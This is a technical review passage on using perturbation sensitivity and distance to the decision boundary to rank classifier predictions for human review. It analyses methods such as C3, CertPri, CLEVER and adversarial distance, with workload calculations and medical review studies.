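In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested whether instability of this kind predicts wrong answers. They left the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before a maths problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with the original prompt and 30 with added sentences, then scored how similar the two sets were. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 16 models, of this score (C3) and three alternatives.

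| Benchmark | C3 | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
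| MMLU statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on all six benchmarks, but its average lead over repeating the same prompt was only 0.04. Paraphrasing did worse than repeating the prompt on every benchmark. Most of the information about errors therefore came from the randomness of the model's answers, which can be measured without changing the input. C3 also fails to detect random guessing, because a model that guesses both with and without the extra sentence gives two similar sets of answers and so appears stable.

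### Why distances differ between groups

Average distance to the decision boundary can differ between classes, or between groups of people, even when the model is equally accurate for all of them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. In their example, a classifier gets every input right, but 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another lie within a certain distance of the boundary. A team that reviewed every input within that distance would check the first subgroup at more than twice the rate of the second and find no errors in either.

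Some of the difference comes from the data. In Levy and Katz's CIFAR-10 results, random changes produced a confident mistake for 2.9% of perturbed cat images but only 0.6% of perturbed truck images. The rates for birds and dogs were close to the rate for cats, perhaps because animals resemble each other more than they resemble trucks. Contrast also matters. Han and colleagues noticed that the images most vulnerable to noise tended to show objects similar in colour to their background.

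Nanda and colleagues tested models that predict a person's age group on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and found that distance to the decision boundary differed between groups of people. In every model, photographs labelled as showing Black people tended to be closer to the boundary and those labelled Asian farther away, which suggests a cause in the data. Other differences varied from model to model, so training also matters. Models first trained on other images showed some of these differences after only one pass through the face photographs.

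Similar differences appear with natural changes. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (Dooley, 2022) reports that commercial face detectors perform worse on corrupted images of people who are older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit. Making a model fairer in other respects does not necessarily help, because fairness constraints can move the boundary closer to the data on average, according to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022).

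With a single review threshold, these differences in distance lead to different rates of review. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people and 100 wrong predictions. In group A, distances are spread evenly from 0 to 3 for correct predictions and from 0 to 1 for wrong ones. In group B, every distance is half as large.

| Thresholds | Group | Sent for review | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
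| 0.5 for both | A | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 for both | B | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.75 for A, 0.375 for B | A | 300 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.75 for A, 0.375 for B | B | 300 | 75 | 25 |

With a single threshold, reviewers check twice as many people in group B, but they catch all of that group's errors and miss half of group A's. Group B is worse off if review means a delay or an intrusive check, while group A is worse off if review protects people from wrong decisions. Separate thresholds remove the difference without adding reviews or reducing the total number of errors caught. However, real distances are unlikely to produce such an exact result, and the team would need to know which group each person belongs to.

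Nanda and colleagues compare distances only for correct predictions. Their results can therefore show which group would face more unnecessary reviews, but not which group's errors reviewers would miss.

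## CertPri: ranking by the cost of moving further into the predicted class

Boundary distance measures how far an input must move before the model predicts a different class. *CertPri* (Zheng, Chen and Jin, 2023) measures movement in the opposite direction. It estimates the smallest change to an input that would raise the probability of the class the model already predicts to a set target. Zheng and colleagues call the size of this change the movement cost, and CertPri ranks inputs with the lowest movement cost first.

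The CertPri paper argues that a correctly classified image already has strong features of its class, so strengthening them further takes a large change. A misclassified image tends to have features of several classes, and a small change can make the predicted class stand out. To check this, the researchers sorted 5,000 ImageNet photographs into ten groups by confidence and searched for the change that would lift each image to a higher confidence. The size of this change differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions (p = 2 × 10⁻⁷), although a small p-value does not mean that the difference was large.

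### The target and the bound

If p is the probability of the predicted class, the target is

min{p × (1 + ln(1 + p)), 1}

Zheng and colleagues call the target the class centre, but it is a probability that differs from input to input. For p = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 1.405 = 0.703.

Finding the exact movement cost would require a search, so CertPri uses a lower bound:

movement cost ≥ (target − p) / L

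L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the probability can change as the input moves. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.01 changes the probability by at most 0.02. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.703 then requires moving the input by at least 0.203/2, or about 0.10. The full title of *CertPri* refers to feature space, but the algorithm changes the input itself and measures the change with the Euclidean norm.

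The numerator, target − p, rises with confidence at first and then falls:

| Probability p | Target | Target − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

The numerator peaks at p = 0.663, where the target reaches its maximum of 1, and equals 1 − p above that. Ranking by the numerator alone would put a prediction with 99% confidence ahead of one with 50%, so any success in finding errors must depend on L.

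### What the gradient contributes

A model with two classes shows how L affects the ranking. Suppose the logit gap changes by 1 for each unit the input moves in the steepest direction. The probability p then changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary and almost zero when the model is very confident. The table compares the cost calculated from the slope at the input with the cost calculated from the steepest slope anywhere.

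| Probability p | Slope at the input | Cost from that slope | Cost from a slope of 0.25 | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 4.60 |

If the slope is taken at the input, the gradient term cancels the fall in the numerator, and for any p above 0.663 the cost is 1/(p × s), where s is the steepness of the logit gap. Since p varies only between 0.663 and 1 for these predictions, s largely determines their order. Boundary distance also has s in its denominator, but its numerator is the logit gap. Among confident predictions, CertPri's ranking is therefore close to a distance ranking that leaves out the logit gap.

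This makes it less obvious that CertPri should find errors. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar logit gaps, sensitivity to mild changes was barely better than chance at identifying wrong predictions. They did not measure gradients, so wrong predictions could still have steeper ones.

The fourth column shows a further problem, which arises when the search region around each input reaches the boundary. L has to cover the steepest slope in that region, so it is 0.25 for all four inputs. The most confident prediction then has by far the lowest cost and is ranked first. In this model, enlarging the search region makes the bound valid over a wider area but worsens the ranking.

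These figures are calculated with the target fixed while the input moves. The printed algorithm recalculates the target at each new point, which raises the first value in the third column from 0.81 to 1.10 and puts the 99% prediction ahead of the 50% one in that column too.

### Estimating the steepest slope

Finding the true L would mean checking the gradient at every point around the input. CertPri estimates it from a sample, using a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). That paper's score, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It divides the logit gap for each rival class by an estimated Lipschitz constant for that gap and takes the smallest result.

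The largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the whole region, which can be estimated using extreme value theory. The theory shows that if the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One family, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. Fitting it to the maxima of several samples gives an estimate of that limit, which is taken as the largest gradient in the region.

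For each input, CertPri takes these steps:

1. Choose ten random points within a small radius R of the input and compute the length of the gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the ten.
3. Repeat with new points until there are six maxima.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the six maxima and take its upper limit as L.
5. Divide target − p by L.

CertPri then sorts the inputs from the lowest result to the highest.

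For CLEVER, Weng and colleagues computed 512,000 gradients and took the maximum from each of 500 batches of 1,024 points, while CertPri takes six maxima from 60 gradients. They also tested the fit of the distribution and found it acceptable for nearly every image. Six maxima are very few for fitting a curve with three parameters, so two runs of CertPri on the same input could give noticeably different costs. Zheng and colleagues chose CertPri's settings by doubling the smallest numbers that worked in a preliminary study.

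### How far "certifiable" applies

The bound on the movement cost follows directly from the definition of a Lipschitz constant, and it holds if L is correct. As printed, the theorem states that every change smaller than the bound reaches the target, but the proof shows that no such change can reach it, which is clearly what Zheng and colleagues meant.

The guarantee does not hold for the algorithm because 60 gradients can miss the steepest part of the region. The estimate of L is then too low and the bound too high, so a change smaller than the bound may reach the target.

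The search radius, R, also matters. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.04 times the largest input value, which is 0.04 for pixels between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.0007. Gradients within the radius do not rule out steeper slopes farther away, so CLEVER caps its score at its own R, while CertPri sets no cap.

The printed algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. A fitted distribution with location u, scale σ and negative shape ξ has an upper limit of u − σ/ξ. For u = 2, σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.6, the limit is 2.5. The algorithm instead divides by −1/ξ, which is 1.67 here. That value would stay the same if every gradient were ten times as steep, so the size of the gradients would not affect the ranking. The code that produced the published results probably used the full limit, since the numerator alone favours very confident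 predictions.

Even a correct bound would mean little for confident predictions. When p is above 0.663, the target is a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never reaches with finite logits. CertPri therefore ranks these inputs by lower bounds on a true movement cost that is infinite for all of them.

CertPri's theorem does not certify which predictions are wrong or where an input will appear in the list, though the word "certifiable" could suggest that it does. A ranking can still be useful without a guarantee.

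### The criticism of CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one. His counterexample rounds each input value to one of a fixed set of levels before it enters the network. The output is then flat almost everywhere, with jumps where the rounded value changes. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures a gradient of zero and scores the network as extremely robust, even if it is as fragile as before. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, which the theory requires, but replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp gives it one, and random samples still almost never land on the ramps.

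Vanishing gradients can have the same effect. Goodfellow's main concern was that CLEVER gives no warning when its estimate fails, so a user cannot tell a failed estimate from a robust model.

The original experiments also contain cases where the estimate was too high. For the Inception-v3 network, the CLEVER score exceeded the size of a successful attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small, but the score was not a lower bound in these cases.

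Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of softmax, and samples many points, so it is likely to escape a small flat area. They added that if the user knows that the model rounds its inputs, the gradient calculation can skip that step. They tested this remedy on an ImageNet network by reducing the colour depth of the images from 8 bits to 3. The average score for random target classes fell from 0.36 to 0.26 instead of rising, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the problem might be able to remove it. Even with this remedy, CLEVER's score is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

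The first two defences are weaker for CertPri, which uses softmax probabilities and only 60 points. Vanishing gradients can also move an input up or down the list. If the estimate of L shrinks more than the numerator, the cost rises and the input drops towards the end. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 when the logit gap is above about 17. The numerator is then zero, so any non-zero L gives a cost of zero and puts an extremely confident prediction at the top.

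### Results on 50 dataset and model pairs

Zheng and colleagues tested CertPri on 50 combinations of dataset, model and test conditions, 44 of them for classification. The data included images, text, speech, radio signals, a citation network and tables. In 24 of the 44 classification combinations, half of the test images were deliberately altered. The table gives RAUC over all inputs for CertPri, the mutation method PRIMA, and DeepGini, which uses only the output probabilities.

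| Test inputs | Pairs | CertPri | PRIMA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classification | 44 | 0.904 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images | 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Half altered to fool the model | 12 | 0.944 | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Half altered to mislead rankings | 12 | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.536 |
| Text | 4 | 0.915 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Speech | 1 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.858 |
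| Citation network | 1 | 0.842 | 0.654 | 0.848 |

The figures for unaltered images are approximate because they come from dividing each method's score on the misleading images by the ratio Zheng and colleagues report between misleading and unaltered images. They imply that CertPri and PRIMA were tied on unaltered images when both had full access to the model. Much of CertPri's overall lead therefore comes from the large share of altered images in the experiment. CertPri held up better on inputs built to mislead rankings, but the attacks targeted the other methods' scores and not its own.

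DeepGini's score of 0.80 on unaltered images is also low. Liu and colleagues measured DeepGini scores of 0.87 to 0.94 on six networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The networks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but DeepGini may have been an unusually weak baseline on the networks Zheng and colleagues chose.

CertPri's lead on text was consistent with its overall result. It ranked behind PRIMA and DeepGini on speech, and slightly behind DeepGini on the citation network. Zheng and colleagues blamed vanishing gradients and increased the search radius from 0.04 to 0.05 times the largest input value. CertPri's scores then rose to 0.913 and 0.882, the highest for both datasets. However, Zheng and colleagues changed the radius after seeing the first results, which a team with unlabelled data could not do. The speech test had only 400 inputs.

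CertPri needs only a numerical output and its gradient, so it also works for models that predict quantities. On the six regression pairs, it scored 0.860 and PRIMA scored 0.726. When only the model's outputs are available, CertPri estimates the gradients from how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. With these estimates, its average RAUC on images was 0.869.

CertPri was much faster than PRIMA. Ranking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-50 took 29 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for DeepGini and 27 minutes for PRIMA. For ImageNet and a ResNet-101, the times were 6 minutes, 1.4 minutes and 4.4 hours. CertPri took only about four times as long as DeepGini, which is surprising because CertPri needs 60 gradients per input and DeepGini needs one prediction. Fixed overhead, such as loading the images, may account for much of DeepGini's time.

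### A later comparison

Li and colleagues included CertPri in their 2026 comparison of ranking methods. They scored each ranking by the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is higher when the errors come earlier on average. Random order scores 50. They tested the methods on the original images, images with natural corruptions such as noise and blur, and sets where half of the images had been altered to fool the model.

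| Dataset | Images | CertPri | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Original | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Corrupted | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Half adversarial | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 72.7 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 65.6 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half adversarial | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| SVHN | Original | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| SVHN | Corrupted | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| SVHN | Half adversarial | 52.2 | 50.3 |

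CertPri did worse than DeepGini on clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs and slightly better on house numbers. Converting the scores for the original CIFAR-10 images to RAUC, using the network's accuracy of 80.3%, gives 0.81 for CertPri and 0.86 for DeepGini. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite order on unaltered images.

The results on adversarial images conflict even more. Zheng and colleagues reported a nearly perfect RAUC of 0.944, while Li and colleagues found that CertPri did no better than random order on two datasets and only slightly better on the third. Both studies included the BIM and C&W attacks, but they used different networks and mixtures of attacks. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat CertPri on all nine sets, but they had no obvious reason to favour DeepGini over CertPri.

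Li and colleagues also measured a smaller speed advantage: CertPri was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast as PRIMA, whereas Zheng and colleagues had measured a factor of about 50. CertPri took about 16 minutes for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 53 minutes for 26,032 images of house numbers. DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second on each dataset, presumably because the output probabilities had already been computed. Li and colleagues could not apply CertPri's official code to their two text classifiers, which used the BERT architecture, so they did not test its reported lead on text.

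## Using distance to decide what a person reviews

A team can review a fixed number of inputs, starting with those closest to the decision boundary, or review every input whose distance to the boundary is below a threshold.

If the team reviews a fixed number of inputs, it knows its workload in advance but not how many errors it will miss, and it has to collect a whole batch before it can rank them. A distance threshold lets the team decide about each input as it arrives. The number of reviews then depends on how many inputs are near the boundary, so a difficult batch can create more work than the reviewers can handle. The team also has to reset the threshold whenever it retrains the model. When Yan and Weng applied adversarial training to a ResNet-18, the median distance of correct predictions nearly quadrupled, so a threshold chosen before that training would have flagged far fewer correct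 predictions after it.

AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a team with a fixed number of reviews uses only the top of it. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) compared two scores for models that outline blood vessels, skin lesions and polyps by classifying every pixel of an image. In four of nine combinations of dataset and network, the score with the better AUROC caught fewer errors when reviewers could check 20% of the pixels.

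### Converting FPR95 into workload

FPR95 is the share of correct predictions that reviewers check when they catch 95% of the errors. Yan and Weng's RAT-trained WRN-28 classified 97.60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so 10,000 predictions would include 9,760 correct ones and 240 errors. With distance as the score, FPR95 was 13.68%. To catch 95% of the errors, reviewers would check 228 wrong predictions and 1,335 correct ones, or about 1,560 in total.

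| Training | Score | FPR95 | Total reviews | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | Distance | 13.68% | 1,560 | 7 |
| RAT | Softmax confidence | 33.76% | 3,520 | 15 |
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 58.73% | 5,960 | 26 |

The middle figure is very uncertain. It averages three runs with a standard deviation of 19.56 percentage points, so the range within one standard deviation is 1,610 to 5,430 reviews. The same range for distance is 1,330 to 1,800. FPR95 varies this much because it depends on very few images. Each test set contained about 8,000 images and 190 errors, and the ten or so errors that the score ranks as safest determine the threshold.

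Yan and Weng's comparison of training methods does not report FPR95 for distance on the ordinary network, so it is unknown how much review work a team that cannot retrain its model would save by using distance.

The same calculation for their other networks shows a smaller benefit on harder datasets. The table gives the reviews needed per 10,000 predictions.

| Dataset | Network | Distance, RAT | Softmax, RAT | Softmax, ordinary |
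|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 2,000 | 2,310 | 4,030 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28 | 4,510 | 4,660 | 5,980 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 5,580 | 5,660 | 6,490 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6,260 | 5,820 | 5,760 |

On ImageNet, using distance on the RAT-trained network would take 500 more reviews than using softmax confidence on the ordinary network. Errors also make up a larger share of the reviews on this dataset. The RAT-trained network misclassifies about 23% of the images, so even with a perfect ranking, a person would have to review about 2,160 of them to catch 95% of its errors.

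### Choosing the threshold

A team can choose a threshold from its costs instead of following the convention of catching 95% of errors. If a review costs €1 and a missed error costs €20, a review is worthwhile when the prediction has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. Distance is not a probability, so the team first has to label a sample of inputs and measure the error rate at different distances. It can then set the threshold at the distance where the error rate equals the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error.

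*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the costs of reviews and missed errors to set a review threshold for language models that moderate online content. Its score uses the probabilities of the model's output tokens and the model's stated confidence, not changes to the input. The paper sets the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of a missed error, so a review should be worthwhile only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. However, the published formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it leaves out the cost of missing the error and then also subtracts that cost. This halves the break-even point to 32% and sends more content to reviewers.

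The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80% of the errors in the inputs they review, the break-even point rises from 64% to 80%.

A threshold chosen without considering costs or error rates can send most predictions to a person for review. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in industrial products and refers a prediction to a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. On 270 test images, the system referred 237 predictions, of which two were wrong. Those two and only 12 correct predictions had confidence below 60%, so a threshold of 60% would have caught both errors with 14 reviews. Two errors are too few to choose a threshold from, but the example shows how much the number of reviews can depend on the threshold.

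### Looking for unusually small distances

The thresholds above are meant to catch as many errors as possible for a given amount of work. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) instead wanted to help people discover a model's weaknesses before relying on it, such as a physician about to start using a diagnostic tool. If a model is 70% confident, 30% of its predictions should be wrong, so finding those errors adds little to what its confidence already shows. Bennette and colleagues therefore searched for errors that occur more often than the model's confidence implies.

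Their search has four steps:

1. Run the Boundary Attack on every input to find a small change that flips the prediction. Measure the change as the average absolute difference per pixel.
2. Plot these sizes against the model's confidence and fit a LOESS curve. LOESS estimates the usual size at each level of confidence from the points nearby, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
3. Subtract the usual size from the size found. Bennette and colleagues call the result the adversarial distance. A negative value means that the input is closer to the boundary than is usual for its confidence.
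4. Ask a person to label the inputs in order, starting with the most negative value.

The following example shows how this order can differ from a plain distance ranking.

| Input | Confidence | Size of change found | Usual size at that confidence | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.012 | −0.006 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.013 | 0.012 | +0.001 |

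Ranking by distance alone puts A first because it is closest to the boundary, but its distance is nearly normal for a prediction with 70% confidence. The adversarial distance ranking puts B first because B needs only half the change that is usual for its confidence.

The first three steps use no labels, and the search needs only the model's predicted class and confidence. The reviewer's labels do not affect the order of the remaining inputs.

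### Errors found and errors expected

Bennette and colleagues judged a search by its standardised discovery ratio, which is

number of errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the inputs labelled

If a person labels 50 predictions that each have 90% confidence, the expected number of errors is 50 × 0.1 = 5. If they find 10 errors, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 2.

A ratio above 1 in a large random sample would mean that the model is overconfident, but the same ratio after a targeted search might not. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and exactly 10 are wrong, so its confidence is accurate on average. If a search picks 20 of these predictions and finds 8 errors, when 90% confidence implies 2, the ratio is 4. The search has used information about errors that the model's confidence does not contain.

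The experiments covered three tasks with two classes each. Bennette and colleagues gave each model a different weakness that would produce confident errors:

| Images | Task | Weakness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Cat or dog | No black cats in the training data | 81% |
| Faces | Male or female | Trained in colour, tested in greyscale | 81% |
| Footwear | Shoe or not a shoe | Trained for three times as long as necessary | 94% |

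Bennette and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each task and used validation data to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. In each run, they drew 2,000 test images at random from those the model had assigned to one chosen class, such as cat, with more than 65% confidence. The search could request 50 labels. They did 1,000 runs for each dataset and search method, and compared their method with random selection, choosing the least confident predictions, and two earlier methods that search through clusters of similar images.

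On the cats and dogs data, the search using adversarial distance found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and more than twice after 50, while the other methods stayed close to the expected rate. Adversarial distance also had the highest ratio of observed to expected errors on the other two datasets. But on the greyscale faces, the other methods also found errors at nearly twice the expected rate, because the model was overconfident in general.

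The ratio falls, so the useful part of the ranking is probably short. If the average confidence stayed the same and the ratio after 50 labels was 2.2, the last 30 labels revealed errors at exactly the expected rate. Bennette and colleagues suggest using adversarial distance to start a larger search and then training a second model on the results to predict where the remaining errors are.

With two classes, inputs with the same confidence also have the same logit gap. The higher discovery ratio is therefore evidence that distance can reveal errors that the logit gap misses, at least among the inputs with the most unusual distances. Kalita and Singh found almost no such benefit, but they applied a few fixed image changes instead of searching for the boundary. Bennette and colleagues built a weakness into each experiment, which may have made the errors easier to find than in practice.

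They did not test a plain distance ranking, so the results do not show how much the fitted curve adds. The search reduces labelling but not computation, because the Boundary Attack has to process all 2,000 images before a person labels the first one.

### Catching errors or learning about the model

Selecting predictions by adversarial distance uncovered fewer errors in total than reviewing the least confident predictions. This is expected, because about a third of predictions with 66% confidence should be wrong. The predictions selected by adversarial distance had about the same confidence as a random selection but contained more errors.

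A team that wants to correct as many answers as possible before anyone relies on them is better off reviewing the least confident predictions. Adversarial distance is more useful for learning what is wrong with the model, since low-confidence errors may have no common cause. In the cats and dogs data, the first six errors it found were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the model had confidently classified as cats. A reviewer could infer from these that the model treats light colours as evidence of a cat, and check the training data for dark cats.

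A team could also combine the two searches by reviewing every prediction below a confidence threshold and using a small part of its budget to review the remaining predictions with the most negative adversarial distances.

### Sensitivity as a trigger for medical review

Recent medical studies propose sending cases to a clinician when the model is sensitive to changes in the image. They apply a few fixed changes to each image instead of searching for the nearest boundary point.

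In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated 42,918 chest X-rays by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They added up how far the four rotations moved each image's features in a network trained on X-rays, then divided the images into four groups by this total. In the most sensitive group, where the features moved furthest, the classifiers missed more of the patients who had the condition. One classifier detected 56% of enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 79% in the second most stable group. Average confidence was also highest in the most sensitive group, so reviewing only low-confidence images would miss many of these cases.

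Shu and colleagues suggest that clinicians review the most sensitive 20% to 25% of X-rays. This group may not contain the most errors, even though the model's detection rate there is low. Its patients were about 11 years younger on average than those in the most stable group, and probably fewer of them were ill. For example, if 5% of a group has a condition and the model misses 44% of those cases, it misses the condition in 2.2% of the group. If 20% of another group has the condition and the model misses 21% of those cases, it misses the condition in 4.2% of that group.

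The classifiers were also better at ranking ill patients above healthy ones in the most sensitive group than in the other groups. Lowering the probability at which the model reports a disease might therefore catch many of the missed cases without extra review, an alternative that Shu and colleagues mention. Reviewing the whole group would also affect patients unequally, covering about 32% of Black patients' X-rays and 24% of White patients' X-rays.

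In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared a model's output for a whole chest X-ray with its average output for five crops of the same image. They counted the quarter of predictions with the largest probability errors as failures. In a simulation on 25,596 X-rays, they referred the 9.2% with the largest disagreement to a radiologist. Of the referred cases, 54.5% were failures, compared with 25% expected from random referral. These referrals caught 20% of all failures. On these X-rays, the model's confidence was worse than chance at finding failures. On ImageNet, confidence was far better than crop disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 compared with 0.64 to 0.72.

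### Whether reviewers are right near the boundary

Workload figures usually assume that reviewers make no mistakes. For WRN-28's three CIFAR-10 workloads, the table is instead based on reviewers who correct 80% of the wrong predictions they see and wrongly change 5% of the correct ones.

| Training | Score | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | Distance | 240 | 124 |
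| RAT | Softmax confidence | 240 | 222 |
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 245 | 345 |

In the last case, review makes the results worse because people check 5,729 correct predictions and wrongly change 286 of them. A ranking that sends fewer correct predictions for review saves time and prevents some of these errors.

None of the studies of perturbation-based review measured how accurately people judge the inputs it selects. Bennette and colleagues used the dataset's labels in place of a reviewer's answers, and neither Shu and colleagues nor Mahbub and colleagues tested their rules with clinicians. Work based on confidence has the same gap. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) sets aside the least confident cases for possible review but evaluates only the remaining predictions.

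In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) used five radiologists' recorded readings of 500 chest X-rays. For each radiologist, they took the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. They ranked the X-rays by how far the model's probability of a disease was from the threshold at which the recommended action changes, so they measured distance in probability rather than in pixels.

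When both kinds of mistake counted equally, having a radiologist review the 10% of X-rays closest to the decision boundary raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a random 10%. Each review near the boundary corrected a net 0.74 decisions on average. These gains do not measure the radiologists' own accuracy, because the final decision combined their answer with the model's probability. With equal weighting, the boundary is at a probability of 50%, where a well-calibrated model is wrong half the time, so each review could correct at most about 0.5 decisions on average. The model's probabilities must have been badly wrong near the boundary, and reviews of a better-calibrated model would raise accuracy less.

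Shah and colleagues improved on the distance ranking by also predicting how the radiologist would respond. Suppose a correct decision to treat a sick patient is worth 5 points and a correct decision not to treat a healthy one is worth 1. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 1/6. The model gives two patients a probability of 0.22, so both are at the same distance from the boundary:

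- **The first patient's condition is easy to see on an X-ray.** There is an 80% chance that the radiologist will find nothing, which would lower the probability to 0.10. Not treating would then be worth 0.9 points and treating 0.5, a gain of 0.4. The expected value of the review is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 points.
- **The second patient's condition is hard to see.** A clear reading would lower the probability only to 0.20. Treatment would still be the better choice, so the review cannot change the decision and has no value.

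With a review budget of 10%, and with missed diseases and unnecessary treatments weighted equally, this method raised accuracy by 8.8 points and beat the distance ranking in 24 of 25 combinations of radiologist and disease. Its advantage nearly disappeared when a missed disease was weighted five times as heavily as an unnecessary treatment. When the weights were reversed, few X-rays were near the boundary and neither ranking helped much.

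People may also find cases near the boundary harder to judge. In *Multimodal Fusion and Transfer Learning for the Detection of Degenerative Parkinsonisms*, which tests a model on brain scans, the clinician's first reading differed from the confirmed diagnosis in two of three edge cases. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Maganti and Gowda had more data, from two people who had each outlined the blood vessels in the same retinal images. The two disagreed on 5.3% of pixels, nearly all within two pixels of a vessel's edge. The uncertainty scores identified the disputed pixels well, with an AUROC of about 0.81, but were close to chance at separating the model's errors from its correct answers on those pixels. Whether a disputed pixel counts as an error depends on whose outline is the reference, so if only one person reviews such cases, the corrections may depend on who that person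 is.

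## Choosing inputs for retraining and repair

A reviewer's correction fixes one answer, but to stop the model from repeating the mistake on similar inputs, a team has to retrain it with newly labelled inputs or edit its weights. Distance to the decision boundary can guide the choice of inputs for both, but the inputs that reveal the most errors do not always improve the model most.

### What a label near the boundary adds

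In the earlier number-line example, the correct class changes at 5 and the model's boundary is at 5.3. Suppose the model always puts its boundary halfway between the nearest labelled points of the two classes, which are at 4 and 6.6. Labelling an input at 9 would leave the boundary where it is, but labelling one at 5.3 shows that it belongs to the upper class, which moves the boundary to 4.65. Labelling an input at 4.65 then moves the boundary to 4.975, so two labels reduce the boundary's error from 0.3 to 0.025.

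Each label at the model's boundary halves the interval that could contain the true boundary. Starting from a range of 0 to 10, ten such labels locate the true boundary to within about 0.01, while random labelling would take about 2,000 labels. Ducoffe and Precioso cite theoretical proofs of a similar exponential reduction in labels in specific cases.

The saving depends on retraining after every label, which is impractical for a deep network. Suppose the team instead labels ten inputs at once, evenly spaced from 5.255 to 5.345. Together, the ten labels move the boundary only to 4.63, about as far as a single label at 5.3 would have, even though five of the inputs are errors, which looks like a good result for a ranking.

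Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, report a ranking that finds errors but selects poor training data. They took digits that an attack had altered to fool a VGG-16 network, retrained the network on the top-ranked ones, and measured its accuracy on other altered digits. KDE in the table measures how unusual an input's features are.

| Selection | Errors found, as a share of the maximum possible | Change in accuracy after retraining |
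|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 99.9% | −4.9 points |
| Random | 92.0% | +18.9 points |
| KDE | 51.9% | +21.7 points |

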